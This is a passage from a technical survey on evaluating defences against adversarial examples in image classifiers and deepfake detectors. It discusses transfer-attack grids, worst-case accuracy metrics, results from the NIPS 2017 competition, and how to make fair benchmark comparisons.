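| Undefended | 85.55 | 15.68 | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 29.82 | 29.47 | 34.84 | 36.41 |

On CIFAR-10, the defended target has the lower error rate against either source, so the defender should always use it. Keeping this choice secret would not help, because the attacker can work it out and will use a defended source, which gives an error rate of 29.47%.

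On ImageNet there is no such stable pair of choices. Against a defended source, the defender does slightly better with an undefended target (34.84% against 36.41%), but if the target is undefended, the attacker should switch to an undefended source and reach 58.16%. The solution is for both sides to choose at random. Let q be the probability that the defender uses an undefended target. The attacker gains nothing from either choice of source when

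58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%. (The attacker should likewise use an undefended source about 5% of the time.) If the defender has to reveal its choice before the attacker moves, its best option is the defended target. The attacker then uses a defended source, and the error rate is 36.41%. Disclosure has cost the defender 0.34 points.

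*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* concludes that hiding whether a model is defended can help the defender. Across nine attacks and two datasets, disclosing this raised the error rate in 11 of 18 games, by at most 1.04 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 on ImageNet. When the attacker may also choose among the nine attacks, disclosure raises the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet and has no effect on CIFAR-10. Hiding the defence therefore helps within the game, but the effect is very small and depends on two features of the set-up.

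The 0.34-point loss assumes that a defender who discloses its policy must commit to a single kind of model. In a zero-sum game, the defender could publish the probability of 21.5% without losing anything, as long as the attacker didn't know which model would handle a given image. The loss therefore comes from giving up the random choice, not from disclosing the policy.

The payoffs also include mistakes on clean images, as the accuracies of Awad and colleagues do. Without any attack, the undefended ImageNet targets have an error rate of 24.22% and the defended ones 28.34%. VNI-FGSM from a defended source adds 10.62 points to the error rate of the undefended targets and 8.07 to that of the defended ones. The undefended target's small advantage against this source comes entirely from its better clean accuracy. If the payoffs counted only the errors that the attack adds, the defended target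 would be better against either source, and disclosure would not hurt the defender in this game.

Letting the attacker use a defended source matters far more than disclosure. When the attacker can choose any of the nine attacks but must use undefended sources, the best attack on CIFAR-10 produces an error rate of 16.89%. Allowing defended sources raises it to 29.47%, an increase of 12.58 points. On ImageNet, the expected error rate rises by 4.22 points. Excluding errors on clean images, the attack does 3.73 times as much damage with defended sources allowed on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as much on ImageNet. Benchmarks that use only undefended sources do not measure this additional damage.

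The defended source's robustness may matter less. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* ranked the defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten as sources against the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the source's robustness and the success of its examples was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten sources, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance, but the test could also easily miss a moderate relationship.

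## Average, worst source and per-image worst case

A target attacked from n sources has n accuracies in its column, and most comparisons reduce them to one number. Averaging is the most familiar method, but the average is always at least as high as the worst-source and per-image worst-case accuracies, and sometimes far higher.

### From a column to one number

The three summaries of target t's column are:

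- the mean over sources, (1/n) · Σₛ A[s,t]
- the lowest cell, minₛ A[s,t], which is the target's accuracy under attacks from its most damaging source
- the per-image worst case, W(t) = (1/N) · Σᵢ minₛ 1{ t(x′ᵢ(s)) = yᵢ }

W(t) counts an image as correct only if the target classifies all n attacked versions of it correctly. The lowest cell uses the same source for every image, while W(t) can use a different source for each.

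For any target and any pool of sources,

R*(t) ≤ W(t) ≤ lowest cell ≤ mean

The first inequality follows from the bound for a single cell. The target's score on the worst allowed version of image i is at most its score on each of the n attacked versions, so it is at most the smallest of those scores. Averaging over images gives R*(t) ≤ W(t). For the second inequality, let s₀ be the source with the lowest cell. The smallest score on image i is at most the score on s₀'s version, and averaging over images gives W(t) ≤ A[s₀,t]. The third inequality holds because the smallest of several numbers is at most their mean.

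All three summaries are therefore upper bounds on robust accuracy, and W(t) is the tightest. When the evaluator adds a source, the lowest cell and W(t) can only fall or stay the same, but the mean rises if the new attack is weaker than average. A developer could thus raise a defence's mean by adding weak attacks to the test.

### An invented example with ten images

Suppose a target model classifies ten unaltered images correctly. The evaluator transfers attacks to it from two other models, A and B, and also runs a weak white-box attack on the target.

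| Attack computed on | Images that fool the target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| Source B | 4, 5, 6 | 70% |
| The target itself | 1, 4 | 80% |

The mean is 73.3% and the lowest cell is 70%. But together the attacks fool the target on six different images, so W(t) is 40%. The white-box attack doesn't lower W(t), because it succeeds only on images 1 and 4, where A or B also succeeds. The column fails the diagonal check because the white-box cell is the highest of the three.

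The three accuracies alone are not enough to work out the 40%. In general they give only a range:

1 − Σₛ (1 − A[s,t]) ≤ W(t) ≤ lowest cell

The left-hand side is the value W(t) takes if no two attacks succeed on the same image. Here it is 20%, so the grid alone shows only that W(t) is between 20% and 70%. With many sources, the left-hand side usually drops below zero and no longer constrains W(t). Evaluators who want to report W(t) have to keep the result for each image.

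The choice of summary can also reverse a ranking. Take a second invented target that all three attacks fool on the same images, 1 to 4. Its cells are all 60%, and so are its mean, its lowest cell and its W(t). The first target is ahead on the mean and the lowest cell, while the second is ahead on W(t), by 60% to 40%. (W(t) doesn't settle which is more robust either, since a better attack could lower both figures.)

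Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-image figure in their evaluation checklist. In their notation, an evaluator should report

meanₓ minₐ f(a(x)), not minₐ meanₓ f(a(x))

where a ranges over the attacks, a(x) is the attacked version of image x, and f is 1 if the model classifies it correctly and 0 if not. (They call this an attack success rate, but the formula takes a minimum, so it only makes sense as an accuracy.) If each attack a is computed on a different source, the first expression is W(t) and the second is the lowest cell. One advantage, they argue, is that it avoids the unhelpful conclusion that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y.

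They also concede that in practice the worst single attack often comes very close to the per-image worst case. AutoAttack's results fit this, since the combined accuracy for the five defences compared earlier was within two points of the accuracy under the best single attack. But all four parts of AutoAttack work on the target itself, and attacks computed on different source models may have much less in common.

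### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede and colleagues measured how far an average over sources can differ from a per-image worst case. Their 60 deepfake detectors cover every combination of six architectures (three convolutional networks and three transformers), two pretraining tasks (ImageNet classification and face recognition) and five sets of training data. Four of these sets each cover one kind of fake: face swaps, transferred facial expressions, wholly synthetic faces or edited faces. The fifth covers all four.

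The attacker wants a detector to accept a manipulated picture as authentic, with a budget of 8/255. Mamede and colleagues used two methods to attack 2,000 manipulated pictures on each of 60 detectors, then tested the results on all 60. Each method gives 3,600 ordered pairs of source and target, of which 60 are white-box and 3,540 are transfers.

One method was a version of AutoAttack without the DLR loss, which needs at least three classes. The other, CW–EOT, combines a loss by Carlini and Wagner with expectation over transformation. It minimises

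E [ max{ mₛ(T(x + δ)) + κ, 0 } ]

Here mₛ is the source detector's score for "manipulated" relative to its decision threshold, so a negative value means the detector accepts the picture. T is a small random rotation, shift and rescaling with added noise, and E averages over these transformations. With κ = 1, the attack continues until the picture scores well below the threshold, even after being transformed. The margin κ and the averaging could each help the examples work on other detectors.

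The table gives average success rates in per cent, counting only pictures that the target classified correctly before the attack. In the last two rows, an attack succeeds on a picture if the target misclassifies the version from at least one permitted source.

| Sources | AutoAttack | CW–EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 99.78 | 99.96 | |
| The 59 others, averaged | 7.21 | 19.52 | |
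| Any of the 59 others | 91.90 | 90.01 | 96.37 |
| Any other with a different architecture and without the target's full training data | 29.71 | 62.59 | 64.48 |

On the pictures initially classified correctly, average accuracy under AutoAttack is 92.8%, while accuracy in the per-image worst case over both attacks is 3.6%. Even the least vulnerable detector misclassified at least one transferred example for 63.06% of its pictures.

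Much of this gap comes from the number of attempts. If each source succeeds 7.21% of the time, independently of the others, all 59 sources will fail on only 0.9279 to the power 59, or about 1%, of the pictures. The observed figure for AutoAttack was 8.1%, so the sources' successes overlap somewhat, but the pool still fools the target on 91.9% of the pictures. W(t) therefore means little without the size of the pool, and a defence tested on 59 sources will tend to look worse than one tested on five.

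Mamede and colleagues think the high figures arise because attacks from different sources succeed on different images. That is plausible, but comparing averages with per-image results cannot distinguish this from the effect of choosing one very well-matched source. The lowest cell for each target would distinguish the two, and readers could calculate it from the released pairwise results.

The last row of the table is for an attacker who can't copy the target's architecture or obtain all its manipulated training pictures. That leaves 30 of the 59 sources for a detector trained on one kind of manipulation, and 40 for a detector trained on all four. Some of the drop in success therefore probably comes from having fewer sources to try, not only from the sources being less similar to the target.

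All 60 detectors were undefended, which leaves open whether the pattern holds for defended ones. It might be weaker there, since undefended sources rarely fool adversarially trained targets at small budgets. Mamede and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

The detectors were also imperfect at their ordinary task, with an average AUROC of 75.3% (50% is guessing) on a mixture of all four kinds of manipulation. Many pictures that a detector classified correctly may therefore have been close to its threshold and easy to push across. Testing the same number of random changes on each picture would show how much of the success depended on the attacks.

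### Which similarities helped the attack

The simple average also hides large differences between sources. To find out which similarities mattered, Mamede and colleagues compared matched groups of source-target pairs. For architecture, they fixed the pretraining and training data of both the source and the target, then subtracted the average attack success for pairs with different architectures from the average for pairs with the same architecture. They repeated this for all 90 eligible combinations and averaged the differences.

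The table gives the resulting gains in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The two families are convolutional networks and transformers, and the family comparison excludes pairs with the same architecture.

| Source and target share | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
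| Training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |
| Architecture family | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |

Every kind of similarity helped both attacks, but their order of importance differed. The exact architecture mattered more than twice as much as anything else for AutoAttack, while pretraining and training data mattered most for CW–EOT. The differences between the two attacks are statistically significant for every row except the last. The main ordering also held when Mamede and colleagues left out any one architecture or any one set of training data.

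They suggest that networks with the same architecture respond similarly to small local changes, that networks trained on the same data learn overlapping features, and that each attack exploits one of these similarities more than the other. They did not measure gradients or features, so this remains a conjecture.

These effects help explain why the restriction on sources hurt AutoAttack so much more than CW–EOT. AutoAttack benefited most from sources with the target's architecture, and the restriction removed all of them. It also removed sources with the target's full training data, but it still allowed shared pretraining, which helped CW–EOT most. Allowing shared pretraining is realistic because many developers start from the same public pretrained networks.

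No group of detectors was reliably better as a source than as a target. Six comparisons, such as attacks from transformers to convolutional networks versus the reverse, showed no significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Some intervals were wide (one ran from −14.9 to +16.5 points), so the study could have missed moderate differences.

### What the attacker would have to know

Evaluators find the per-image worst case by choosing the best source for each picture after the target has classified all the versions. An attacker with one attempt and no access to the target can't do this. If they picked one of the 59 sources at random, they would succeed on about 7% of pictures with AutoAttack or 20% with CW–EOT, far below the per-image worst case of 96%.

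Mamede and colleagues accept the point and call their figures "portfolio upper bounds rather than expected performance without target feedback", but they maintain that weak transfer from one source is not evidence of a robust target. They are right about robust accuracy, because R*(t) depends on whether a harmful change exists within the budget, not on whether anyone could have guessed which source would produce it.

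Someone estimating the risk from a particular attacker needs to know how many attempts that attacker gets. Let cᵢ be the number of sources, out of n, whose version of image i fools the target. If the attacker tries k different sources at random and needs only one success, the target's expected accuracy is

V(k) = (1/N) · Σᵢ C(n − cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sources from n. The fraction is the chance that none of the k chosen sources works on image i. With one attempt, V(1) is the mean over sources, and with n attempts, V(n) is W(t). In the ten-image example, counting the weak white-box attack as one of three sources, expected accuracy falls from 73.3% with one attempt to 53.3% with two and 40% with three. An evaluator who has the per-image results can report this whole curve.

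The lowest cell represents an attacker who knows the best source for this target but must use it for every image. Knowing only the target's architecture also helps. Among the deepfake detectors, AutoAttack's average success was between 21% and 32% when the source had the target's exact architecture, compared with 7.21% over all sources.

A person spreading deepfakes may well have many attempts, because they can upload several versions of a picture and need only one to get through. Using every source and both attacks would take at most 118 uploads per picture, well under the 1,000 queries that NIST gives as a typical limit for recent query attacks. If a platform blocked accounts after a few rejected uploads, the attacker's success rate would stay closer to the mean.

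### The NIPS 2017 competition

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017 that ranked defences by the mean. Some teams submitted defended classifiers and others submitted attack programs, which had to fool unknown classifiers without querying them. The final round had 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted ones. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret images resembling those in ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255 chosen at random for each batch of 100 images. The resulting grid had attack programs in its rows instead of source models.

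A defence's official score was its mean accuracy over all attacks that ran successfully. After the competition, the organisers also calculated its accuracy under the single most damaging attack, which they called the worst score. This is the defence's lowest cell in the grid, not a per-image worst case. The table gives both scores in per cent for the top five entries, the entry with the highest worst score, and the best of the organisers' baselines.

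| Rank | Entry | Mean | Lowest cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5 | 26.7 |
| 4 | erko | 91.2 | 29.2 |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1 | 6.8 |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| 56 | Baseline | 77.3 | 1.9 |

Moraes's entry was 8 points behind the winner on the mean and almost 42 points ahead on the lowest cell.

A single strong attack barely changes the mean. TSAIL's raw score was 691,044 correct answers, or 95.3%, which implies 725,000 classifications, or 145 attacks on 5,000 images, so each attack counts for 0.7% of the mean. The attack that made TSAIL's defence fail on 88% of images lowered its mean by only about 0.6 points. The mean also includes the targeted attacks, which Kurakin and colleagues describe as much weaker than the untargeted ones.

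The baseline's results show how much a mean depends on the attacks. The baseline, an Inception ResNet v2 that Tramèr and colleagues had trained with Ensemble Adversarial Training, came first of 70 entries in the first development round, with a mean of 95.3%. They then released the model, so other teams could use its weights to compute attacks, and TSAIL made it one of eight source models for the winning untargeted attack. In the final round, its mean was 77.3% and its lowest cell was 1.9%. The release probably explains the 1.9%, but it can't explain the whole fall in the mean, because the images were different and attacks had improved generally.

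Both iyswim and Moraes built on this released model. The iyswim entry randomly resized and padded each image first, and Moraes's entry randomly perturbed it. Tramèr and colleagues observe that entries using their training method did better against the worst attack. The method can't have been enough on its own, because the baseline used it too. The random steps seem to have made most of the difference, possibly because attacks computed on the released model did not account for them. Moraes's 53.6% may therefore depend heavily on attackers not knowing the complete defence.

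Randomised defences also complicate a per-image worst case, because their chance errors add up over the attacks. With 145 attacks, W(t) could be close to zero even if none of the attacks had any effect. To avoid this, an evaluator can use one set of random draws to find the most damaging version of each image, then measure accuracy on those versions with fresh draws.

In an unfinished draft, Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, objects to averaging over attacks altogether, because security depends on how a defence withstands attacks aimed at it. DEEPSEC, a platform for testing attacks and defences, had given its highest average on CIFAR-10 to a simpler form of adversarial training than that of Mądry and colleagues, which Carlini considers strictly stronger. (Averaging may not have been the only cause, since he also found faults in the platform's version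 of the stronger method.)

Even the lowest cell for TSAIL's winning entry overstated the defence's robustness. The entry used the high-level guided denoiser, which fell to 0% accuracy under Uesato and colleagues' white-box attack. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, got the same result on the version its developers released. They used ordinary PGD on ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the smallest in the competition, and could also make the defended classifier output any label they chose.

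## What a fair comparison has to hold equal

The organisers of the NIPS 2017 competition tested every defence on the same secret images and against the same attack programs. Separately published results often don't share even these conditions, so when they are compared, a gap between two defences may come from differences in the tests. Most studies of fair testing compare attacks rather than defences, but their lessons apply here too, because a row of a grid is only as informative as the attack used to produce it.

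### Images, preprocessing and budget

If each target is tested only on the images it classifies correctly when they are unaltered, a poor classifier gets an easier test than a good one, because the harder images are excluded. Many benchmarks therefore keep only the images that every model classifies correctly. For TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 transfer attacks, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, chose 5,000 ImageNet images that ten models all classify correctly. This tests every target on the same images, but they are probably harder to attack than most, so the accuracies don't apply to the whole test set.

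Each target should also receive images preprocessed as they would be in use. Many ImageNet classifiers first resize an image and then crop its centre, which disturbs the attacker's change. In tests by Li and colleagues, targets averaged 86.16% accuracy on I-FGSM examples from a ResNet-50 without this step, and 87.79% with each target's own preprocessing. Including the step for only one of two defences could therefore give that defence an advantage of about 1.6 percentage points.

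Two papers that both report on "ResNet-50" may have tested different networks, because the same architecture can have different weights. Wang and colleagues point out that the torchvision library now has newer ResNet weights, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust.

The budget and norm must also match, and the image the target receives must stay within the budget. Several studies test adversarial examples with fractional brightness levels, which an ordinary image file cannot store. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the examples as PNG or JPG files before testing. Saving as PNG only rounds the values, which cannot break a budget that is a whole number of levels. JPG compression can change a pixel by several levels, so an evaluator who uses it should check the saved file against the budget.

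Attacks with the same budget can differ in how visible their changes are. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, an expanded version of their 2022 study, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 23 attacks using five measures of how noticeable a change is. Almost all the transfer attacks were more noticeable than PGD under the same ℓ∞ limit. This matters if a person is expected to look at the images, but it does not affect the upper bound that a cell gives.

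### Equal effort in tuning

Using the same attack settings on every target can make a comparison unfair. In Croce and Hein's tests, for example, the PGD step size that worked best against the defence of Mustafa and colleagues was the worst choice for most other models. An evaluator can instead try the same range of settings on every target and report the lowest accuracy for each.

A transfer attacker can't tune the attack on the target, so the evaluator has to choose the settings elsewhere. Li and colleagues tuned on 500 separate images, but used the same ten models that served as targets in the benchmark. They therefore repeated the test on 15 other models. Their conclusions held, except that a different combination of attack and source came first.

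The choice of basic attack often matters more than the refinements papers add to it. In TA-Bench, plain I-FGSM left an average accuracy of 91.58% over ten sources, which would make ten undefended networks look robust. Adding a form of momentum and several random changes to the image at each step reduced this to 42.42%. NAA, which attacks the features in a network's inner layers, improved on plain I-FGSM by 19 points but not on the stronger version (42.60%).

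Some attacks also do more work per step than others. Variance tuning, for example, computes 20 extra gradients at each step, on randomly altered copies of the image. Li and colleagues found that simple baselines averaging the same number of gradients did better than variance tuning and two similar methods. Zhao and colleagues report a similar result for attacks that transform the image. DI, an early attack that randomly resizes and pads the image, beat all its successors when every attack could use the same number of copies.

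Wang and colleagues ran more than 100 attacks under the same conditions and found that many did not beat older ones. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM had average success rates of 36.3% and 39.9%, while the earlier VMI-FGSM reached 52.7%. But the benchmark fixes only the number of steps, and VMI-FGSM's variance tuning computes extra gradients at each step, so part of its lead probably comes from extra computation.

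A single attack, even a well-tuned one, can misrepresent the gap between two targets. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023), Yu, Gu and colleagues computed nine attacks on a ResNet-50 and tested them on 17 other networks. The targets included VGG-16 and a dynamic network, which processes a reduced version of the image first and smaller regions only if its confidence is still low. PGD examples fooled VGG-16 on 40.86% of images and the dynamic network on 7.65%, a gap of 33 points. With TI, an attack that optimises the change over shifted copies of the image, the rates were 31.16% and 23.68%, a gap of less than 8 points. TI was the weakest of the nine attacks against VGG-16 and the strongest against the dynamic network.

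### How long to run an attack

In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and criticised the custom of comparing them after a fixed number of steps, usually 10 for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, the closest thing to a convention was 40 steps. When they ran targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201, the success rate of MIDI-FGSM rose from under 20% to nearly 80% with more steps, and the longer run still took less time than 40 steps of Admix-FGSM. SMI-FGSM looked slightly better than MIDI-FGSM after 100 steps, but each of its steps took almost twice as long, and MIDI-FGSM was ahead when both had 30 minutes per batch of images.

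An attacker also cannot tell from the source model when to stop. The attacks succeeded on their source models almost at once, while success on the target kept rising long afterwards. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, however, success peaked after about ten steps and then fell, although the loss on the source was still increasing. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that more steps can weaken momentum attacks, and recommend publishing a curve of transfer success against the number of steps.

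An evaluator who plots a target's accuracy against the number of attack steps can report two values from the curve. The accuracy at a number of steps fixed in advance estimates what an attacker without access to the target would achieve. The lowest accuracy on the curve is a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, but a real attacker would need feedback from the target to find it.

Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until their success levels off, and comparing them at equal computing time rather than equal numbers of steps. Equal time suits a comparison of attacks, but in a comparison of defences it would favour slow defences such as DiffPure on the diagonal, because the attacker would complete fewer steps against them. Each white-box attack should run until the target's accuracy stops falling, however long that takes.

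Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks that have the same information. The query attack ODS-RGF had access to four source models and needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, which had none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models by trying transferred examples first and using queries only on the images where those failed. It then needed 117 queries.

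Finally, they recommended harder tests, such as adversarially trained targets, smaller budgets and targeted attacks, because nearly every attack succeeds in the easy cases. Later benchmarks have adopted some of this advice. In their 2026 tests, Wang and colleagues include five defences and a separate set of targeted attacks, but still give each untargeted attack ten steps. They ask that future papers report the computation used, but do not equalise it themselves.

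### The same sources for every target

Testing two targets with attacks from different sources mixes the strength of the attacks with the strength of the defences. Using the same sources for both is necessary but may not be enough, because a source can be more closely related to one target than to the other.

If the fixed models that supply examples for Ensemble Adversarial Training are also sources in the test, the defence has already seen attacks like the ones it faces, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it resists attacks from other models. The evaluator should leave such sources out for every target, not just for the defence that trained on their examples. The same applies to types of attack. Zhao and colleagues found that a defence can overfit to attacks that resemble those used to develop it, and they give DiffPure's weakness against smooth changes as an example.

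A source model can also give the attacker an advantage if it is closely related to the target. A defence built on a public network is closely related to that network, while a defence trained from scratch may have no similar model among the sources. Results from the network a defence was built on should therefore go in a separate row.

The type of source model can reverse a ranking, so the pool should contain several types, with a separate result for each. Attacks tend to transfer best between models trained in the same way, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the models' shared reliance on certain image frequencies.

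A pool with one source per architecture can also be unrepresentative, because models with the same architecture can differ as sources. TA-Bench includes three vision transformers, ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, that share an architecture but were trained differently. Under one attack designed for transformers, the other models averaged 18.61% accuracy on examples from DeiT-B and 35.93% on examples from ViT-B.

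### Defences as each other's sources

Many grids have no separate pool of source models, so the evaluator computes attacks on each defence under comparison and tests them on all the others. This saves work but creates a problem on the diagonal, where the source and target are the same defence.

If the evaluator leaves out the diagonal and averages the rest of each column, each target's average omits a different source, the target itself. In the invented grid below, three defences resist attacks from any given source equally well, but examples computed on P are much stronger than the others. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

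| Source | Target P | Target Q | Target R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 45 | 45 |
| Q | 65 | – | 65 |
| R | 65 | 65 | – |
| Mean | **65** | 55 | 55 |
| Lowest cell | **65** | 45 | 45 |

P leads by 10 points on the mean and 20 on the lowest cell, only because it never has to face its own attacks.

The size of this advantage follows from the earlier division of a cell into an overall average μ, a source effect a(s), a target effect b(t) and an interaction. Without the interaction, and with n models that are all both sources and targets, the mean of column t without its diagonal cell is

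μ + b(t) − a(t)/(n − 1)

because the source effects of all n models sum to zero, so those of the other n − 1 models sum to −a(t). A model whose examples are stronger than average has a negative a(t), which raises its mean. If its examples lower accuracy by 15 points more than average, the gain is 7.5 points in a grid of three models and 1.7 points in a grid of ten. Adding models does not reliably help the lowest cell, since the strongest source can still be the one that P avoids.

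When a defence masks its gradients, attacks computed on it are weak, so they raise the mean accuracy of the other defences but leave its own unchanged.

Keeping the diagonal in the mean causes a different problem, because the ranking of two defences can then depend on how many models are in the grid. With n models, the white-box result has a weight of 1/n and the average transfer result has a weight of (n − 1)/n. For example, one defence might have 10% accuracy under white-box attack and 80% under every transfer attack, while another has 50% and 65%. Their means are 62.5% and 61.3% in a grid of four models, but 45% and 57.5% in a grid of two.

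The same thing happens in published results for attacks. Wang and colleagues average each attack's success over 13 models, including the ResNet-50 used as the source. The attack VA-I-FGSM beats plain FGSM on that average, 32.3% to 30.3%, but FGSM is ahead on the other 12 models, 28.7% to 26.7%. VA-I-FGSM led on the 13-model average only because it fooled its own source on 99.4% of images, compared with 49.2% for FGSM.

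### Separating the sources from the defences

The simplest remedy is to use source models that are not among the defences being compared. The evaluator should choose them before seeing any results and run all of them against every target. The white-box results then go in a separate row, where they can still serve for the diagonal check.

If no outside pool is available, the evaluator can compare the defences two at a time, using only attacks from the other models. For P and Q in the invented grid, the only remaining source is R. Both have 65% accuracy against its attacks, so the false lead disappears. This method needs at least three models, and when few sources remain, the result for a pair can depend heavily on which ones they are.

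In one comparison from TA-Bench, this correction removes more than half of a source model's lead. Li and colleagues use the same ten models as sources and targets and leave out the diagonal. With the attack SGM, the other nine models averaged 28.80% accuracy on examples from ViT-B and 31.97% on examples from ResNet-50, which puts ViT-B ahead as a source by 3.2 points. However, the ResNet-50 average includes ViT-B, its most resistant target, while the ViT-B average includes ResNet-50. Over the eight targets that both sources attacked, the accuracies are 28.6% and 29.9%, a lead of 1.3 points.

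Excluding the target's relatives creates the same problem on a larger scale. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) excludes every source whose architecture resembles the target's, which leaves about 45 of 48 models on average. This is realistic if the attacker does not know the architecture, but a target from a large family of networks loses more sources, and probably more dangerous ones, than a target with no relatives.

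### Sampling error and training seeds

A cell based on N images has an approximate 95% margin of error of

1.96 · √( A(1 − A) / N )

where A is the accuracy as a fraction. At 50% accuracy, the margin is about ±10 points with 100 images, ±3 with 1,000, ±1.4 with 5,000 and ±1 with 10,000.

Using the same images for both defences can make the comparison more precise. Let b be the number of images that only the first defence classifies correctly under attack, and c the number that only the second does. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/N, and its standard error is

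√( b + c − (b − c)²/N ) / N

Suppose that, among 1,000 images, 80 are classified correctly only by the first defence and 50 only by the second. The 3-point difference in accuracy has a standard error of 1.14 points and a margin of about ±2.2, so it is larger than chance would normally produce. This margin is roughly half what separate samples would give at accuracies near 50%. It shrinks as the defences agree more often, because images on which they agree add no noise. Like the per-image worst case, this calculation needs the result for every image.

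These margins describe particular trained networks. A claim about a defence as a method also has to allow for differences between training runs. Suppose three copies of a defence score 47%, 50% and 53%. Their average is 50%, but the 95% margin for the method's average is about ±7.5 points, because three runs give only a rough idea of the variation. Only more training runs would reduce this part of the uncertainty; more test images would not. For large networks, extra runs are often too expensive. A single run of each defence is enough to compare two sets of weights, but not to attribute a small difference to the training method.

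### Clean accuracy can reverse the ranking

Even a well-run test can support two opposite rankings if the defences have different clean accuracies. Take two invented defences, tested on the same images and sources:

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy under attack | **76%** | 72% |
| Percentage points lost | 19 | **8** |
| Share of correct answers lost | 20% | **10%** |

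Defence A is more accurate under attack, but it loses a fifth of its correct answers, while B loses a tenth. A would therefore rank ahead of B in a paper that reports accuracy, but behind it in one that reports the attack success rate over initially correct images.

Accuracy under attack is how often the system will be right if every image comes from an attacker. The share of correct answers lost is the chance that the attack will spoil an answer that would otherwise have been right. Someone choosing a system to use usually needs the accuracy, while someone studying what the attack does needs the share.

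In practice, only a fraction p of images may come from an attacker. A's overall accuracy is then 95 − 19p per cent and B's is 80 − 8p per cent, so A is more accurate for every p between 0 and 1. If A had instead fallen to 60 per cent under attack, its overall accuracy would be 95 − 35p per cent, and B would be more accurate if more than about 56 per cent of images were attacks.

A can lose more accuracy than B even if it is no easier to attack on any given image. Suppose A correctly classifies every image that B does, plus another 15% of the test set that B gets wrong before any attack. A might lose 8 points on the shared images and 11 on the additional ones. On the shared images, both defences would then fall from 80% of the test set to 72%. A's overall loss would be larger only because it started with more of the difficult images, which are easier to attack. Reporting accuracy on the images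 that both defences initially classify correctly, alongside accuracy on the full test set, would reveal this.

### Measuring distortion as well as success

A success rate at a single budget also doesn't show how large a change each attack needed. If every transfer attack fails at 4/255 and succeeds at 16/255, neither result shows which source was best. Maho and colleagues therefore measure the size of the change. They take its direction from the source model, then move the image in that direction until the target misclassifies it. The distortion is the Euclidean size of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, which gives a typical change per value on the scale from 0 to 255.

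They then compare the transfer attack with a white-box attack and a query attack on the same target:

T[s,t] = ( D_query − D_transfer ) / ( D_query − D_white )

Each D is the average distortion an attack needs over the test images. The score is 1 if the transfer attack does as well as the white-box attack, 0 if it matches the query attack, and negative if it needs more distortion than the query attack. For example, if the white-box attack needs 0.2, the query attack 9.7 and the transfer attack 5, the score is 4.7/9.5, or about 0.49.

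Maho and colleagues calculated this score using 48 ImageNet models as both sources and targets, on 100 images that all 48 classified correctly. For each image, they took the smallest distortion from four white-box attacks and the smallest from three query attacks with 2,000 queries each. The average score for sources with a different architecture from the target was below zero, so a randomly chosen source was on average worse than the query attack. The best single source for each target scored above zero but below 0.5, and choosing the best source for each image raised the score only to about 0.5.

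The method favours transfer attacks because it assumes that the attacker can find the exact point along the direction where the target fails. In practice, finding that point takes a few queries. The assumption makes the low scores more convincing, although 100 images is a small sample.

Maho and colleagues argue that a source can also have a high success rate because attacks on it make unnecessarily large changes. Fooling a robust source takes a large change, and the same change may fool any weak target, even if its direction is poorly chosen. This applies mainly to attacks that stop once they have fooled the source. PGD and similar attacks usually continue until they have used most of the budget, whichever source they run on.

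The score measures how useful a source is against a target, with the target's own robustness deliberately removed. A very robust target and a very weak one can have the same score, so the score can't rank defences. To rank them, the evaluator should report the distortions themselves, starting with D_white.

The score can also reveal a poor white-box attack. If a defence masks its gradients, D_white may be larger than D_transfer. The score then rises above 1, as long as the query attack needs the largest change of the three. This is the same failure that the diagonal check detects, measured in distortion instead of accuracy.

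### What a published grid should state

- which way round the grid is, what each cell counts and over which images
- the exact weights and preprocessing of every model, and whether each diagonal cell uses one trained model or two copies
- the budget and norm, and whether the examples were saved as image files before testing
- each attack's settings, how the evaluator chose them, the number of gradient computations and a curve showing that the attack had run for long enough
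- the full list of sources, with any that a defence was trained on or built from
- white-box results in a separate row, outside every average of transfer results
- each target's clean accuracy
- the number of test images and training runs, with margins of error
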